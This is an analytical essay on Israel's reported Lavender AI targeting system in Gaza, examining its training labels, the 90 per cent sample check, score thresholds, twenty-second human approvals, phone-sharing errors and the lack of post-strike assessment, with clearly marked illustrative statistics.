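A defender of the wider label could point out that Hamas controlled both the police and the military wing, and that some men may have served in both. A part-time fighter's police work could leave more traces in his phone records than his fighting does. Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters, so the training team may have had few examples of them and used government employees as the nearest substitute. And if an analyst examines every name afterwards, as the military says, a label that is too wide takes up some of the analyst's time but doesn't leave fighters undiscovered, as a label that is too narrow would.

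That last argument is sound for a search tool, but it depends completely on the later examination. Abraham's sources said that officers checked only that junior targets were male.

Some police officers also serve in the military wing, but this is a weak reason to label the whole force, since the team could have labelled those officers individually as fighters. In a hypothetical force of 1,000 officers, 100 of whom are also fighters, labelling everyone would add 100 correct labels and 900 wrong ones. The program would learn mostly what police officers have in common, such as their shifts and their calls to the station, which cannot distinguish the fighters from the other officers.

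If 900 of the 1,000 were fighters, the label would be right far more often. The military may believe the overlap in Gaza is large, but it has not published a figure. The case for the label is even weaker for civil defence workers, since none of Abraham's sources said they were commonly fighters too.

Despite the shortage of examples, the team did not have to use doubtful ones. Lavender probably used positive-unlabelled learning, which lets designers leave people of unknown status unlabelled instead of marking them as civilians. If so, the team could have labelled the police officers whom analysts had identified as fighters and left the rest of the force unlabelled.

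## The sample check two weeks into the war and the 90 per cent figure

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then gave sweeping approval for officers to use its lists. Until then, according to Abraham, Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool. His sources said that after that, the army essentially asked them to treat the machine's decision about a man as an order.

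The Guardian attributes the sampling and cross-checking to Unit 8200, so the unit that developed Lavender also tested it. The unit was adjusting the algorithm and its search parameters in the same few weeks. If it made some of those changes after the check, the 90 per cent figure applies to a version of the program that officers were no longer using.

The officers' dates do not fit together well. B. said that in the first week the army allowed fifteen civilian deaths for each junior militant AI marked, which suggests that these strikes began before the check. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If he is right, much of it came before the check that supposedly justified it. Another source said the army began targeting everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, which fits the reported order of events better.

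### What the accounts leave out

Nobody has published the results of the check. The officers' accounts also leave out:

- the exact size of the sample;
- the score threshold at the time, and how many people were then on the list;
- who the reviewers were, and whether they had helped to build the system;
- whether they went back to intercepted calls and other raw intelligence, or read a summary;
- whether they saw a person's score before deciding;
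- what they did when the evidence was unclear;
- whether anyone repeated the check.

Abraham refers in one place to "internal checks", so there may have been more than one, but no officer describes a second sample.

The way reviewers counted unclear cases could have changed the accuracy figure substantially. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so reviewers may have had little on file to compare with Lavender's classification for many of the men in the sample. Suppose that they looked at 300 people and found 200 clear operatives, 30 clear mistakes and 70 people for whom the intelligence was inconclusive. They would report 90 per cent accuracy if they accepted Lavender's classification of those 70, 87 per cent if they left the 70 out, and 67 per cent if they required positive evidence for every name.

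### What a sample of flagged people measures

Abraham's sources speak of "accuracy", which in statistics usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag someone. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this can be a poor measure, because a program that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. Similarly, if 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were fighters, a program that flagged nobody would be almost 99 per cent accurate.

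The reviewers looked only at people whom Lavender had flagged, so their 90 per cent figure estimates precision (the share of flagged people who were operatives), not recall (the share of operatives who were flagged). A random sample of flagged people is the right way to estimate precision. A list of 1,000 names that includes 900 operatives has the same precision as a list of 37,000 that includes 33,300.

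Measuring recall would have been much harder. If there were 10,000 operatives among the 2.26 million people Lavender had not flagged, a random sample of 300 of them would contain one or two operatives. The unit could instead have kept some known militants out of the training data and counted how many Lavender found. That would have been easier, but it would have measured only how well Lavender found men like those already on file, who may have differed from the junior fighters the army was looking for.

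The reviewers could not have learned much about particular groups either. Suppose 2 per cent of the people on the list were civil defence workers, all flagged wrongly. A sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and these errors would lower overall precision by only two percentage points. Abraham's sources said the mistakes followed patterns. Besides police and civil defence workers, they said, Lavender wrongly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

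The same number of errors can also give very different percentages, depending on the denominator. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were not operatives, 10 per cent of the list was wrong, but those 3,700 would be only about 0.16 per cent of all non-operatives in Gaza. A defender of the system could truthfully say that it left more than 99.8 per cent of non-operatives off the list.

### From a few hundred names to 37,000

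Even a well-drawn sample has a margin of error. Suppose that reviewers checked 300 people and found 270 correct. The standard error, which measures how much such a result typically varies from sample to sample, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula when a share is close to 100 per cent, gives an interval of about 86 to 93 per cent. On a list of 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names. A sample of 900 people with the same 90 per cent result would narrow the range to about 3,000 to 4,500.

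These figures are illustrative and refer to names on a list, not deaths. The army did not necessarily strike everyone Lavender marked, and nobody has published how many it struck.

The larger problem is applying the sample's result to the 37,000 people on the list at its peak. A random sample represents only the list staff drew it from. If the list was shorter in mid-October and grew later because officers lowered the threshold, the people added had lower scores, and the program was probably wrong about a larger share of them.

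Suppose staff sampled a list of 10,000 names and correctly estimated its precision at 90 per cent. A lower threshold then adds 27,000 names, of which only 60 per cent are correct.

| Illustrative part of the list | Names | Share correct | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, from which staff drew the sample | 10,000 | 90 per cent | 1,000 |
| Names added by the lower threshold | 27,000 | 60 per cent | 10,800 |
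| Whole list | 37,000 | 68 per cent | 11,800 |

Applying the 90 per cent figure to the whole list would give 3,700 wrong names, but the list would contain more than three times that many. Neither the reviewers nor the statisticians who calculated the margin of error would have made a mistake. The interval of 86 to 93 per cent accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for a later change in the list.

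Lavender had no single error rate, since its precision depended on the threshold and on whom the reviewers counted as an operative. Later writers have nevertheless treated the result of the sample check as a fixed error rate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems enable authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the factors that expand Israel's coercive capacity.

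### More names than known fighters

The size of the list allows a rough check of the 90 per cent figure. C. spoke of "another 36,000 waiting" after a strike had been called off, which fits the reported peak of 37,000. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were operatives, the list held 33,300 operatives, more than the 25,000 to 30,000 people in the military wing of Hamas according to prewar US and Israeli estimates.

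Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so the two numbers do not necessarily conflict. But even if the system had found every Hamas fighter, between 3,300 and 8,300 of the correct names would have had to belong to Islamic Jihad members.

No classifier finds everyone. The number of operatives on the list can be written in two ways, which must give the same answer:

names on the list × precision = all operatives × recall

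If Lavender found 80 per cent of all operatives, and 90 per cent of the people it marked were operatives, there must have been about 41,600 operatives. Islamic Jihad would then have had about 11,600 to 16,600 fighters. Neither Abraham nor The Guardian estimates how many it had.

The prewar estimates may also have been too low, especially if Israel had not been tracking junior fighters. The comparison therefore cannot disprove the 90 per cent figure, but the figure is hard to apply to the list at its peak unless Islamic Jihad was large, the estimates were far too low, or reviewers counted people outside the military wings as correct identifications.

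### Affiliated with Hamas, or a member of its military wing

Abraham describes the check's result in two ways. In one passage he says Lavender had reached 90 per cent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another he says the 10 per cent it got wrong "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". A ministry clerk is affiliated with Hamas in some sense without belonging to its military wing, so he would count as correct under the first description and as an error under the second.

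Both descriptions are Abraham's own wording. He may have meant the same thing by them, or the reviewers may never have settled on one definition. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock describes the score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to" militant groups, which would include even more people than affiliation does.

Suppose again that reviewers accepted 270 of 300 people, and that 30 of the 270 worked for a ministry or the civil defence service and had no role in the military wing. Precision is 90 per cent for affiliation with Hamas, but 80 per cent, or 240 out of 300, for the military wing. The narrower definition doubles the number of errors from 30 to 60, although the program and the sample are the same.

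Whether this happened depends on which definition the reviewers used. If they used the training team's reportedly loose definition, they would have had no reason to object when the program flagged a rescue worker.

Reviewers may use the same evidence as the machine, as well as the same definition. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza change phones constantly during war, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. He said the automatic mechanism for matching numbers to people was not fully reliable. If a database still links a phone to a militant who has given it to his cousin, the program may treat the cousin's movements as the militant's. A reviewer who looks up the number in the same database will find the militant's name and conclude that the program was right.

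In a hypothetical sample of 300, reviewers find 30 obvious mistakes and accept the other 270, which gives a precision of 90 per cent. But 45 of the 270 are people whom the database has confused with someone else, so the true precision is 225 out of 300, or 75 per cent. Checking 3,000 people the same way would narrow the margin of error around 90 per cent but not bring the result closer to 75, because the reviewers would be measuring how often they agreed with the machine.

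An independent source, such as an informant who knew the cousin, could expose this kind of mistake. The Guardian's word "cross-checking" suggests that Unit 8200 compared Lavender's output with other intelligence. Before the war, the unit had reportedly required two pieces of human-derived intelligence for each prediction. None of the officers said that the reviewers applied this rule to the several hundred names they checked, but if they did, the check was much stronger than a search of the same database.

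Seeing the score can influence a reviewer. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks on military AI, warns that people defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong and place too much confidence in statistical inferences. Unit 8200 could have guarded against this by hiding the scores and mixing the people Lavender had flagged with people it had not. If a reviewer had then approved 90 per cent of the flagged people and half of the others, this would have shown that his standard of proof was too low.

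### The check and published testing standards

Despite these gaps, the check is the only reported time that people reviewed Lavender's selections in bulk against intelligence. The staff drew their sample at random and reported a substantial error rate. They also had time to judge each person for themselves, provided they had the evidence in front of them.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains why this kind of check matters legally, using Lavender as an example without assuming that the reports are true. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is lawful, and Wolf thinks customary law probably requires the same. He says the first possible precaution in choosing how a system classifies people is to establish how often it wrongly flags someone. A commander needs that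 rate to decide whether the method distinguishes well enough between fighters and civilians, and how many civilians a further precaution would spare.

Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two flagged people in ten with one that is wrong about one in 100, and points out that halving the errors does far more good in the first case. By that reasoning, a 10 per cent error rate is a reason to check more. On a list of 37,000 people, halving the errors would remove 1,850 wrong names. The army reportedly used the sample result instead to justify no longer requiring anyone to examine the intelligence behind each name.

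Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that testing should cover the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators, the chain of command and the speed at which they all work. They also want governments to prove before deployment that such a system can operate within the law. Human Rights Watch says militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are using the battlefield as the testing ground. Lavender fits that description, since the reported check took place during the war and apparently covered only the machine's selections.

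The US Department of Defense has published more detailed requirements. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, calls for an independent set of test cases that does not overlap with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. The 2025 guidebook adds that labels must be both accurate and relevant to the mission. If the mission is to find fighters, a label that correctly identifies a man as working for the Hamas government would fail the relevance requirement.

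| What the standards or critics call for | Source | What is known about Lavender's check |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases that the developers have not seen | Department of Defense manual | The unit that developed Lavender ran the check |
| Labels relevant to the mission | Department of Defense guidebook | The reviewers' definition of an operative is unclear |
| Measures such as precision and recall | Department of Defense manual | The officers give one figure, for precision |
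| Monitoring and further tests when the system or its surroundings change | Department of Defense manual | No officer describes a second sample |
| Tests of operators working at full speed | Shoker and Dorsey | No officer describes one |

Keeping test cases separate from training data may have been especially important for Lavender, because it scored almost everyone in Gaza, presumably including the known militants used to train it. Those men would have scored highly, and if staff sampled from everyone above the threshold, some of them may have ended up in the sample. This could have hidden a lower accuracy on new names, and finding new names is the reason for having such a system. Suppose that 180 of 300 sampled people were already known militants, and that 90 of the other 120 were operatives. The accuracy would be 90 per cent for the whole sample (270 of 300) but 75 per cent for the new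 names.

The comparison with US standards is limited because they do not bind Israel and both documents came out more than a year after the check. They also describe what the Pentagon asks for, which may differ from what it does. Shoker and Dorsey report that staff at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. Still, keeping test cases apart from training cases was standard practice in machine learning long before October 2023, and a unit with its own data science centre would have known that.

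### The defence of statistical error

Some of the officers thought a known error rate was good enough. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them told Abraham. He said the protocol was to go ahead even without knowing for sure that the machine was right about someone, because you knew that "statistically it's fine". Another said there was no time in war to incriminate every target, and that he was willing to accept the margin of error and the risk of attacking by mistake. B. said the system had proven itself.

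There is a serious argument for accepting some errors, since no army can be certain about every target. Wolf points out that even a uniform is only a sign that someone probably belongs to the enemy's forces, and soldiers rely on it because the connection is usually very strong. He also sees no inherent reason why an AI system must make more mistakes than people. If officers working without Lavender would have been wrong about 20 per cent of their targets, a system that was wrong about 10 per cent would have spared civilians.

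But nobody has published an error rate for officers working without Lavender, and B.'s comparison with a grieving soldier shows the human alternative at its worst. The army could also have had calm analysts check the names Lavender produced, as the military says it did. A cancer screening test would be excellent if 90 per cent of the people it flagged had cancer, because doctors would confirm each result with a biopsy before operating.

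The argument about time depends on how long a useful check would have taken. If an analyst needed half an hour for each name, 200 analysts working ten hours a day could have checked 37,000 names in just over nine days. If each name took a full day, they would have needed about six months. The army could also have concentrated on the doubtful cases. In the invented list with 68 per cent precision, 10,800 of the 11,800 errors are among the 27,000 people with lower scores, so analysts could have skipped the other 10,000 names and still examined most of the errors.

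Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses a method for its speed has created the time pressure itself, and so cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify targets. This is persuasive for junior operatives, whom one officer called "garbage targets". If killing one of them gained the army so little, it would usually have lost little by waiting a few days to check his name. Wolf's test weighs that military loss against the civilians whom a precaution would save. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, so a single wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

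The officers' rule also applies the 90 per cent average to everyone on the list, though the program's accuracy may vary with a person's score. It may be right about 98 per cent of the people with the highest scores and only 70 per cent of those just above the threshold. An officer who approves a man from the second group because of the average would then be accepting a 30 per cent risk of error while believing it is 10 per cent.

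A policy of tolerating a certain error rate at least requires someone to keep measuring it. Lavender's features reportedly included frequent changes of address and phone number. As the bombing drove families from one shelter to another and people lost or shared their phones, many civilians would have begun to show the same signs. Unless the unit corrected for this, their scores could have risen even if their loyalties had not changed, and a precision figure from mid-October would have become less reliable with each week of displacement.

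## Score thresholds and twenty-second approvals in the first weeks of bombing

After the army authorised the use of Lavender's lists, officers faced constant demand for more targets. "They really shouted at us," B. told Abraham. He said they got through the targets they had very quickly, and that on days when too few people scored above the threshold, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

The demand came from as high as the prime minister. When Halevi said two days into the war that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu answered "I don't care about targets" and told him to bring down buildings, according to the newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites. A reservist called "David" in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* served in a surveillance unit that the army turned into a targeting unit when the war began. He said his superiors wanted to show success, "so they lowered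 their standards". He does not say that his unit used Lavender, so his account is evidence of pressure on intelligence staff but not of what happened to Lavender's scores.

### Who moved the threshold

A steady demand for names can lower a score threshold without anyone deciding to accept more errors. If, for example, 3,000 people score above 90 and the army strikes 300 of them a day, none are left after ten days unless new intelligence raises other people's scores. Officers who still have to deliver 300 names a day must then choose people with lower scores. The number of strikes the army wants then determines the threshold, and the error rate follows from it.

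B. does not say who lowered the threshold. His "we" could mean his own operation room, Unit 8200 or the army as a whole. In his 2023 lecture Colonel Yoav said "we rank the results and determine the threshold", which suggests that his data science centre made the choice at that time. The Guardian reports that commanders wanted a continuous supply of targets and that Unit 8200 adjusted the search parameters, but it does not identify who gave the order. No officer gives the threshold as a number or says whether a lawyer had to approve a change.

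The only reason B. gives for lowering the threshold is the shortage of names. He does not mention anyone rechecking the system's accuracy after the change, although a lower threshold usually means a larger share of the names are wrong.

Some decisions about the size of the operation were made far down the ranks. One of Abraham's sources said that he noticed the number of attacks had fallen, so "totally of my own accord" he added about 1,200 people to the software that tracked targets to their homes. It made sense to him then, he said, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and such decisions "were not made at high levels". He exposed these people to attack without changing Lavender's threshold, since they may already have been above it.

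The list peaked at 37,000 people and shrank at times. Nobody has said how many of those people officers approved as targets.

### An approval, as B. describes it

For a junior target, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. Lavender marked a person whose score was above the threshold, and the name reached an officer.
2. The officer checked that the target was a man, which B. did by voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day.
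3. If the target was a man, the officer had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man entered his family's home.
5. The air force bombed the house. B. remembers it coming at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses his team had marked.

Officers were not required to read the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had marked someone. Some may have been able to, since The Washington Post reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. But the army had essentially asked officers to treat the machine's output as an order, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". None of Abraham's sources describes rejecting a target because the evidence against him was weak.

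The whole list would have taken very little time to check in this way:

37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

At 20 seconds a name, one person working ten hours a day would finish the checks in three weeks. According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock early in the war. If they shared the checks equally, each would spend 41 minutes on them. If every check took ten times as long, each soldier would still need only about seven hours. The soldiers had other work, including recommendations from the Gospel, and the casualty estimate took extra time. Still, it is hard to believe that the army could spare only 20 seconds for a name.

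B. said the first week's limit of fifteen civilian deaths for each junior militant later dropped to five and then rose again. Officers "didn't really count people" that first week because they couldn't tell who was at home.

A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit used a cruder method for a planned bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software divided the number of phones connected to a nearby mobile tower by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building showed green, and a commander could decide whether to bomb it. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's position that a preset number of acceptable deaths never means automatic approval.

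Even a perfect count of the household would not have tested Lavender's label, because the estimate covers only the people around the target, who is assumed to be an operative. If he is actually a civilian, the estimate leaves out his death, and killing him brings no military gain to weigh against the other deaths.

### What a man's voice can show

According to Abraham's sources, officers checked the target's sex because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a female target was probably a machine error. The check works well for catching that error, and it would also expose a case in which an operative's wife was now using his phone.

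| What has gone wrong | Would listening for a man's voice reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Lavender has marked a woman | Yes |
| An operative's wife now has his phone | Yes, if she is the one speaking |
| His son, brother or friend now has his phone | No |
| The man has the same name and nickname as an operative | No |
| The man is a police officer or a rescue worker | No |
| The man left Hamas years ago | No |
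| The target is a boy whose voice has broken | No |

The last row is there because one source said Lavender had marked some minors. He said operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition".

The check adds little precision. If a list of 1,000 people had the 90 per cent precision the army reportedly found in its sample, 900 would be operatives. If 10 of the other 100 were women, removing them would raise precision to 90.9 per cent. If 50 were women, it would rise to 94.7 per cent.

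The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of operatives for each person who is not one:

odds after the check = odds before ÷ share of the wrongly marked people who are men

In the first case, the check raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 10 to 1. This assumes that every operative is a man and that the officer never mishears. The check helps more when more of the people wrongly marked are women, and it doesn't help if they are all men. The Guardian describes the 37,000 as men. If Unit 8200 had already taken women off the list, an officer who heard a male voice would have learned almost nothing except that a woman did not have the phone.

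The check that targets were male also could not make up for a lower threshold. If 60 per cent of the newly added people were operatives and a tenth of the rest were women, removing the women would raise the share of operatives only to 62.5 per cent.

Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, we learn "remarkably little about who is being killed" from a human signature. The list of 1,000 supports his argument for approvals of the kind B. describes. An officer would approve 900 operatives and 90 civilian men, and his approval would look the same for all of them.

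Listening for longer would have helped only if the officer was trying to find out whether the man was an operative. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), by the film's directors, describes an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and who then approved the bombing. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". The article does not connect him with Lavender, but he had far more to go on than a man's voice, and what he heard was reason to doubt the strike.

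### Shared phones and shared names

B. said a common error occurred when the target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". The army would then bomb that person in his house with his family. B. said most of the mistakes caused by Lavender were of this kind, but he does not explain how officers discovered them.

A mistake like this can happen even when Lavender's score is correct. The program may rightly identify a fighter, who then gives his phone to his brother, and the tracking software follows the phone. To hit an operative, the army needs both the right man and the right phone. If 90 per cent of the names were correct, and 90 per cent of the men still had the phones on file, only 81 per cent of strikes would be aimed at an operative:

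0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The second figure is invented, but there is reason to think that phones were a poor guide in those weeks. David told the London Review of Books that mobile networks were down and that people connected to the military wing had thrown away their phones and gone underground. If the more careful fighters had stopped using their phones, any phone still in use was more likely to be carried by someone else.

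The military had at least one way to catch these errors. A soldier told The Washington Post that it obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. That could reveal that a cousin was carrying the phone. He said the matches seemed accurate. But a match could not show whether the person belonged in the database, and some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

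Telling apart two men with the same name requires a different check, such as comparing their dates of birth, fathers' names or addresses. This is ordinary clerical work that might take only a few minutes, but none of the officers describes it as part of approving a junior target.

### From two corroborating sources to none

Two people told The Washington Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence for each Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. The soldier who described the photographs said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

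That last statement is the best support for B.'s account from outside Abraham's report, although the newspaper's source may have been one of the same six officers. The source said that cutting the work in half was "okay, because it's war", but "then they sometimes cut all the work".

B. remembers a similar decline in checking. "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," he told Abraham. As it kept "getting it right", officers came to rely on it and checked only that the target was a man. He does not say how they knew it was right. If they were relying on their own early checks, they had no new evidence after dropping them.

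The rule on sources would have made much more difference than the voice check. As an illustration, an analyst checking the earlier list of 900 operatives and 100 wrong names might find a confirming source for 80 per cent of the operatives and, by mistake, for 20 per cent of the others.

| Requirement before approval | Operatives approved | Wrong names approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90 per cent |
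| A man's voice | 900 | 90 | 90.9 per cent |
| One confirming source | 720 | 20 | 97.3 per cent |
| Two confirming sources | 576 | 4 | 99.3 per cent |

These rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the two sources are independent. Two informants repeating the same rumour provide little more evidence than one. The table also shows why an army short of targets would want to relax the rule. The voice check lets it attack all 900 real operatives, while requiring two sources would make it leave 324 of them alone, at least until more intelligence arrives.

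By these accounts, the army reduced the evidence it required while also, on some days, accepting lower scores. A lower threshold would have been easier to defend if the army had required more evidence for the people it added. For example, it could have required one source to approve someone with a very high score and two for someone near the bottom of the list.

A second signature would not necessarily have helped. The Washington Post found that senior commanders could not tell from the intelligence reports they received whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official was unsure whether even the person preparing the report knew. A commander could therefore sign believing that an analyst had already examined the evidence.

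### How typical were the twenty seconds?

The Washington Post reports a much longer approval time than B.'s twenty seconds. It says many analysts in the target centre had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, which could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

Both accounts could be true. The newspaper's range covers buildings as well as people, and a senior commander would have received more attention than a junior fighter. B. was describing a stage of the war after the earlier checks had lapsed. His figure of 20 seconds is good evidence of how he worked, but it is not an average for the Israeli military.

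Later articles have made the figure look better supported than it is. In July 2025, The National's *Data-driven deaths* presented a "20-second decision review" as a finding of its own investigation. The researcher it quotes, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, says only that she has "heard" that operators took about 20 seconds to check that a target was male. The National links this to "time constrained targets", which soldiers must strike quickly. But B. was working through a list of people whom the army would bomb whenever they came home, so he was not rushing to hit a target before it escaped.

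The National also reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80 per cent confidence that a target was legitimate. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works for a machine-learning company, told the paper that the figure might be 95 per cent for a low-value target and as low as 60 per cent for a high-value one. David Kovar, a specialist with US Defense Department contracts, also gave the 80 per cent figure. The article does not say that either man had used Lavender, and Daniels was partly repeating what others had told him.

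It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Kovar was talking about a person spotted above ground, moving between buildings, so his 80 per cent might be confidence that a camera had recognised the right man, rather than that he was a fighter. The claim that low-value targets needed 95 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the account of B., who says junior men received almost no scrutiny. The military may have become stricter by 2025, but these figures do not show what threshold it used in October 2023.

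Abraham's sources disagree about how long the mass strikes went on. E. said they lasted a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The other source described "tens of thousands" of people being added to a tracking program a few weeks into the war, which is hard to reconcile with E.'s timeline. But adding a man to the program did not mean that the army bombed him, so the list may have kept growing while the strikes slowed. If E. is right, officers may never have reached most of the 37,000.

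### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Controlled experiments have found that people give up sound judgements when a machine disagrees with them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its recommendation. It disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decisions most times it disagreed, and they did substantially worse as a result.

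Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some reason to worry about the poorly trained soldiers whom The Washington Post describes, although the participants were members of the public whose decisions put no lives at risk.

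In both experiments, people were free to reject the advice. Officers were in a similar position during the first stage B. describes, when they still looked for signs that the machine was wrong. The experiments fit the later stage less well, because the army had told officers to accept the machine's answer and B. was no longer forming an opinion of his own to give up about whether a man was a fighter. Better training in resisting machine advice would have done little for officers who only had to listen for a man's voice.

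### A cold machine and grieving soldiers

B. told Abraham that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier." Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted the machine more than he trusted a grieving soldier.

He has a point about consistency, because a program applies the same calculation to every person's records regardless of how its operators feel. A grieving officer who chose targets himself might see a militant in every young man with a suspicious phone call, and nobody could rerun his reasoning to find the mistake.

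But a consistent program also repeats its errors, and grief could still affect the decisions people made about using it. B. himself said the atmosphere in the army was at first "painful and vindictive." People working in that atmosphere decided when to lower the threshold, how many civilians could die for each junior militant and which checks to drop. The two-source rule had protected against angry officers as well as a faulty program, because an officer needed evidence from someone else before he could act.

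B.'s last remark is also about how the work felt. Approving a death was easier when a machine had selected the man, whether or not it had selected correctly.

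## What was learned about wrong identifications after the strikes, 2023 to 2026

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence carried out a bomb damage assessment after the army tried to kill a commander. Staff listened to the phone calls of bereaved relatives to find out whether he had died and how many civilians had died with him. According to the last part of Abraham's report, which the website Green Social Thought republished, the army abolished these assessments in this war to save time, at least for junior militants whom AI had marked.

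An intelligence source had told Local Call much the same in January 2024. The source said that staff did the assessment only for senior operatives, and that for everyone else the air force reported whether the building had blown up. "You don't know exactly how many you killed, and who you killed," the source said. This person may also have been one of the six officers in the April report, so the two accounts may not be independent.

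If they are right, B. could not have learned from the strikes that the machine was "getting it right", because officers often did not know whether a junior target had died, let alone whether he had been a fighter.

### Absent men and mislabelled men

Some mistakes came to light anyway. Three sources told Abraham that the army had bombed a family's home and later found out that the target had not been inside. Another source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family to another house by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

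These are mistakes about where a man was, and Lavender may still have correctly marked him as a fighter. They are easier to discover than a wrong label because the man is alive and may use his phone again. If a bomb kills an electrician whom Lavender wrongly marked, his phone stops being used just as a fighter's would, so the strike looks like a success.

Even a full bomb damage assessment would have caught only some of the labelling mistakes. As Abraham describes it, the procedure established whether the intended person had died and who had died with him. It could have revealed that a militant had given his phone to his brother, because the relatives would have been mourning the brother. But if the army had killed a rescue worker because his calls resembled those of other rescue workers in the training data, the assessment would have confirmed that the intended man was dead without establishing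 whether he was an operative.

### Mistakes that never reached the training data

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the London defence think tank, says the findings of such assessments should go back into the models that process and analyse intelligence. Otherwise a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions change from those it was trained on.

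Suppose Lavender has marked 40 men only because they bought phones that once belonged to militants. If analysts discover this after the first three strikes, they can correct the phone records and take the other 37 men off the list. Without that check, all 40 men would be struck because of the same error.

The army could have estimated the error rate by investigating a random sample of 300 strikes, with about the same margin of error as a check of 300 names. Analysts could also have used evidence that appeared only after the attack, such as what relatives and colleagues said about the dead man.

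RUSI found no indication that the military was trying to learn from its strikes. However, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military says it assesses the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. RUSI also argues that deaths are fairly easy to verify from journalists' reports, Gaza's Health Ministry and Israel's own surveillance. This argument is more convincing for the number of dead than for their roles, because the ministry's totals do not separate militants from civilians.

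### The database of named fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian revealed a classified database in which Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate recorded the deaths of militants. +972 published the joint investigation's findings in *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. The journalists obtained the database's figures, but not the names or the intelligence attached to them.

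The database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the army had acquired. The journalists could not verify those documents.

| Entry in the database, May 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Hamas operatives | 34,973 |
| Islamic Jihad operatives | 12,702 |
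| All names, counting members of both groups once | 47,653 |
| Operatives certainly dead | 7,330 |
| Operatives probably dead | 1,570 |

The army believed that it had killed about 8,900 named operatives, most of them junior. According to a source familiar with the database, specific intelligence supported each death recorded as certain. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named operatives made up about 17 per cent of the dead, or 14 per cent if only the deaths recorded as certain are counted.

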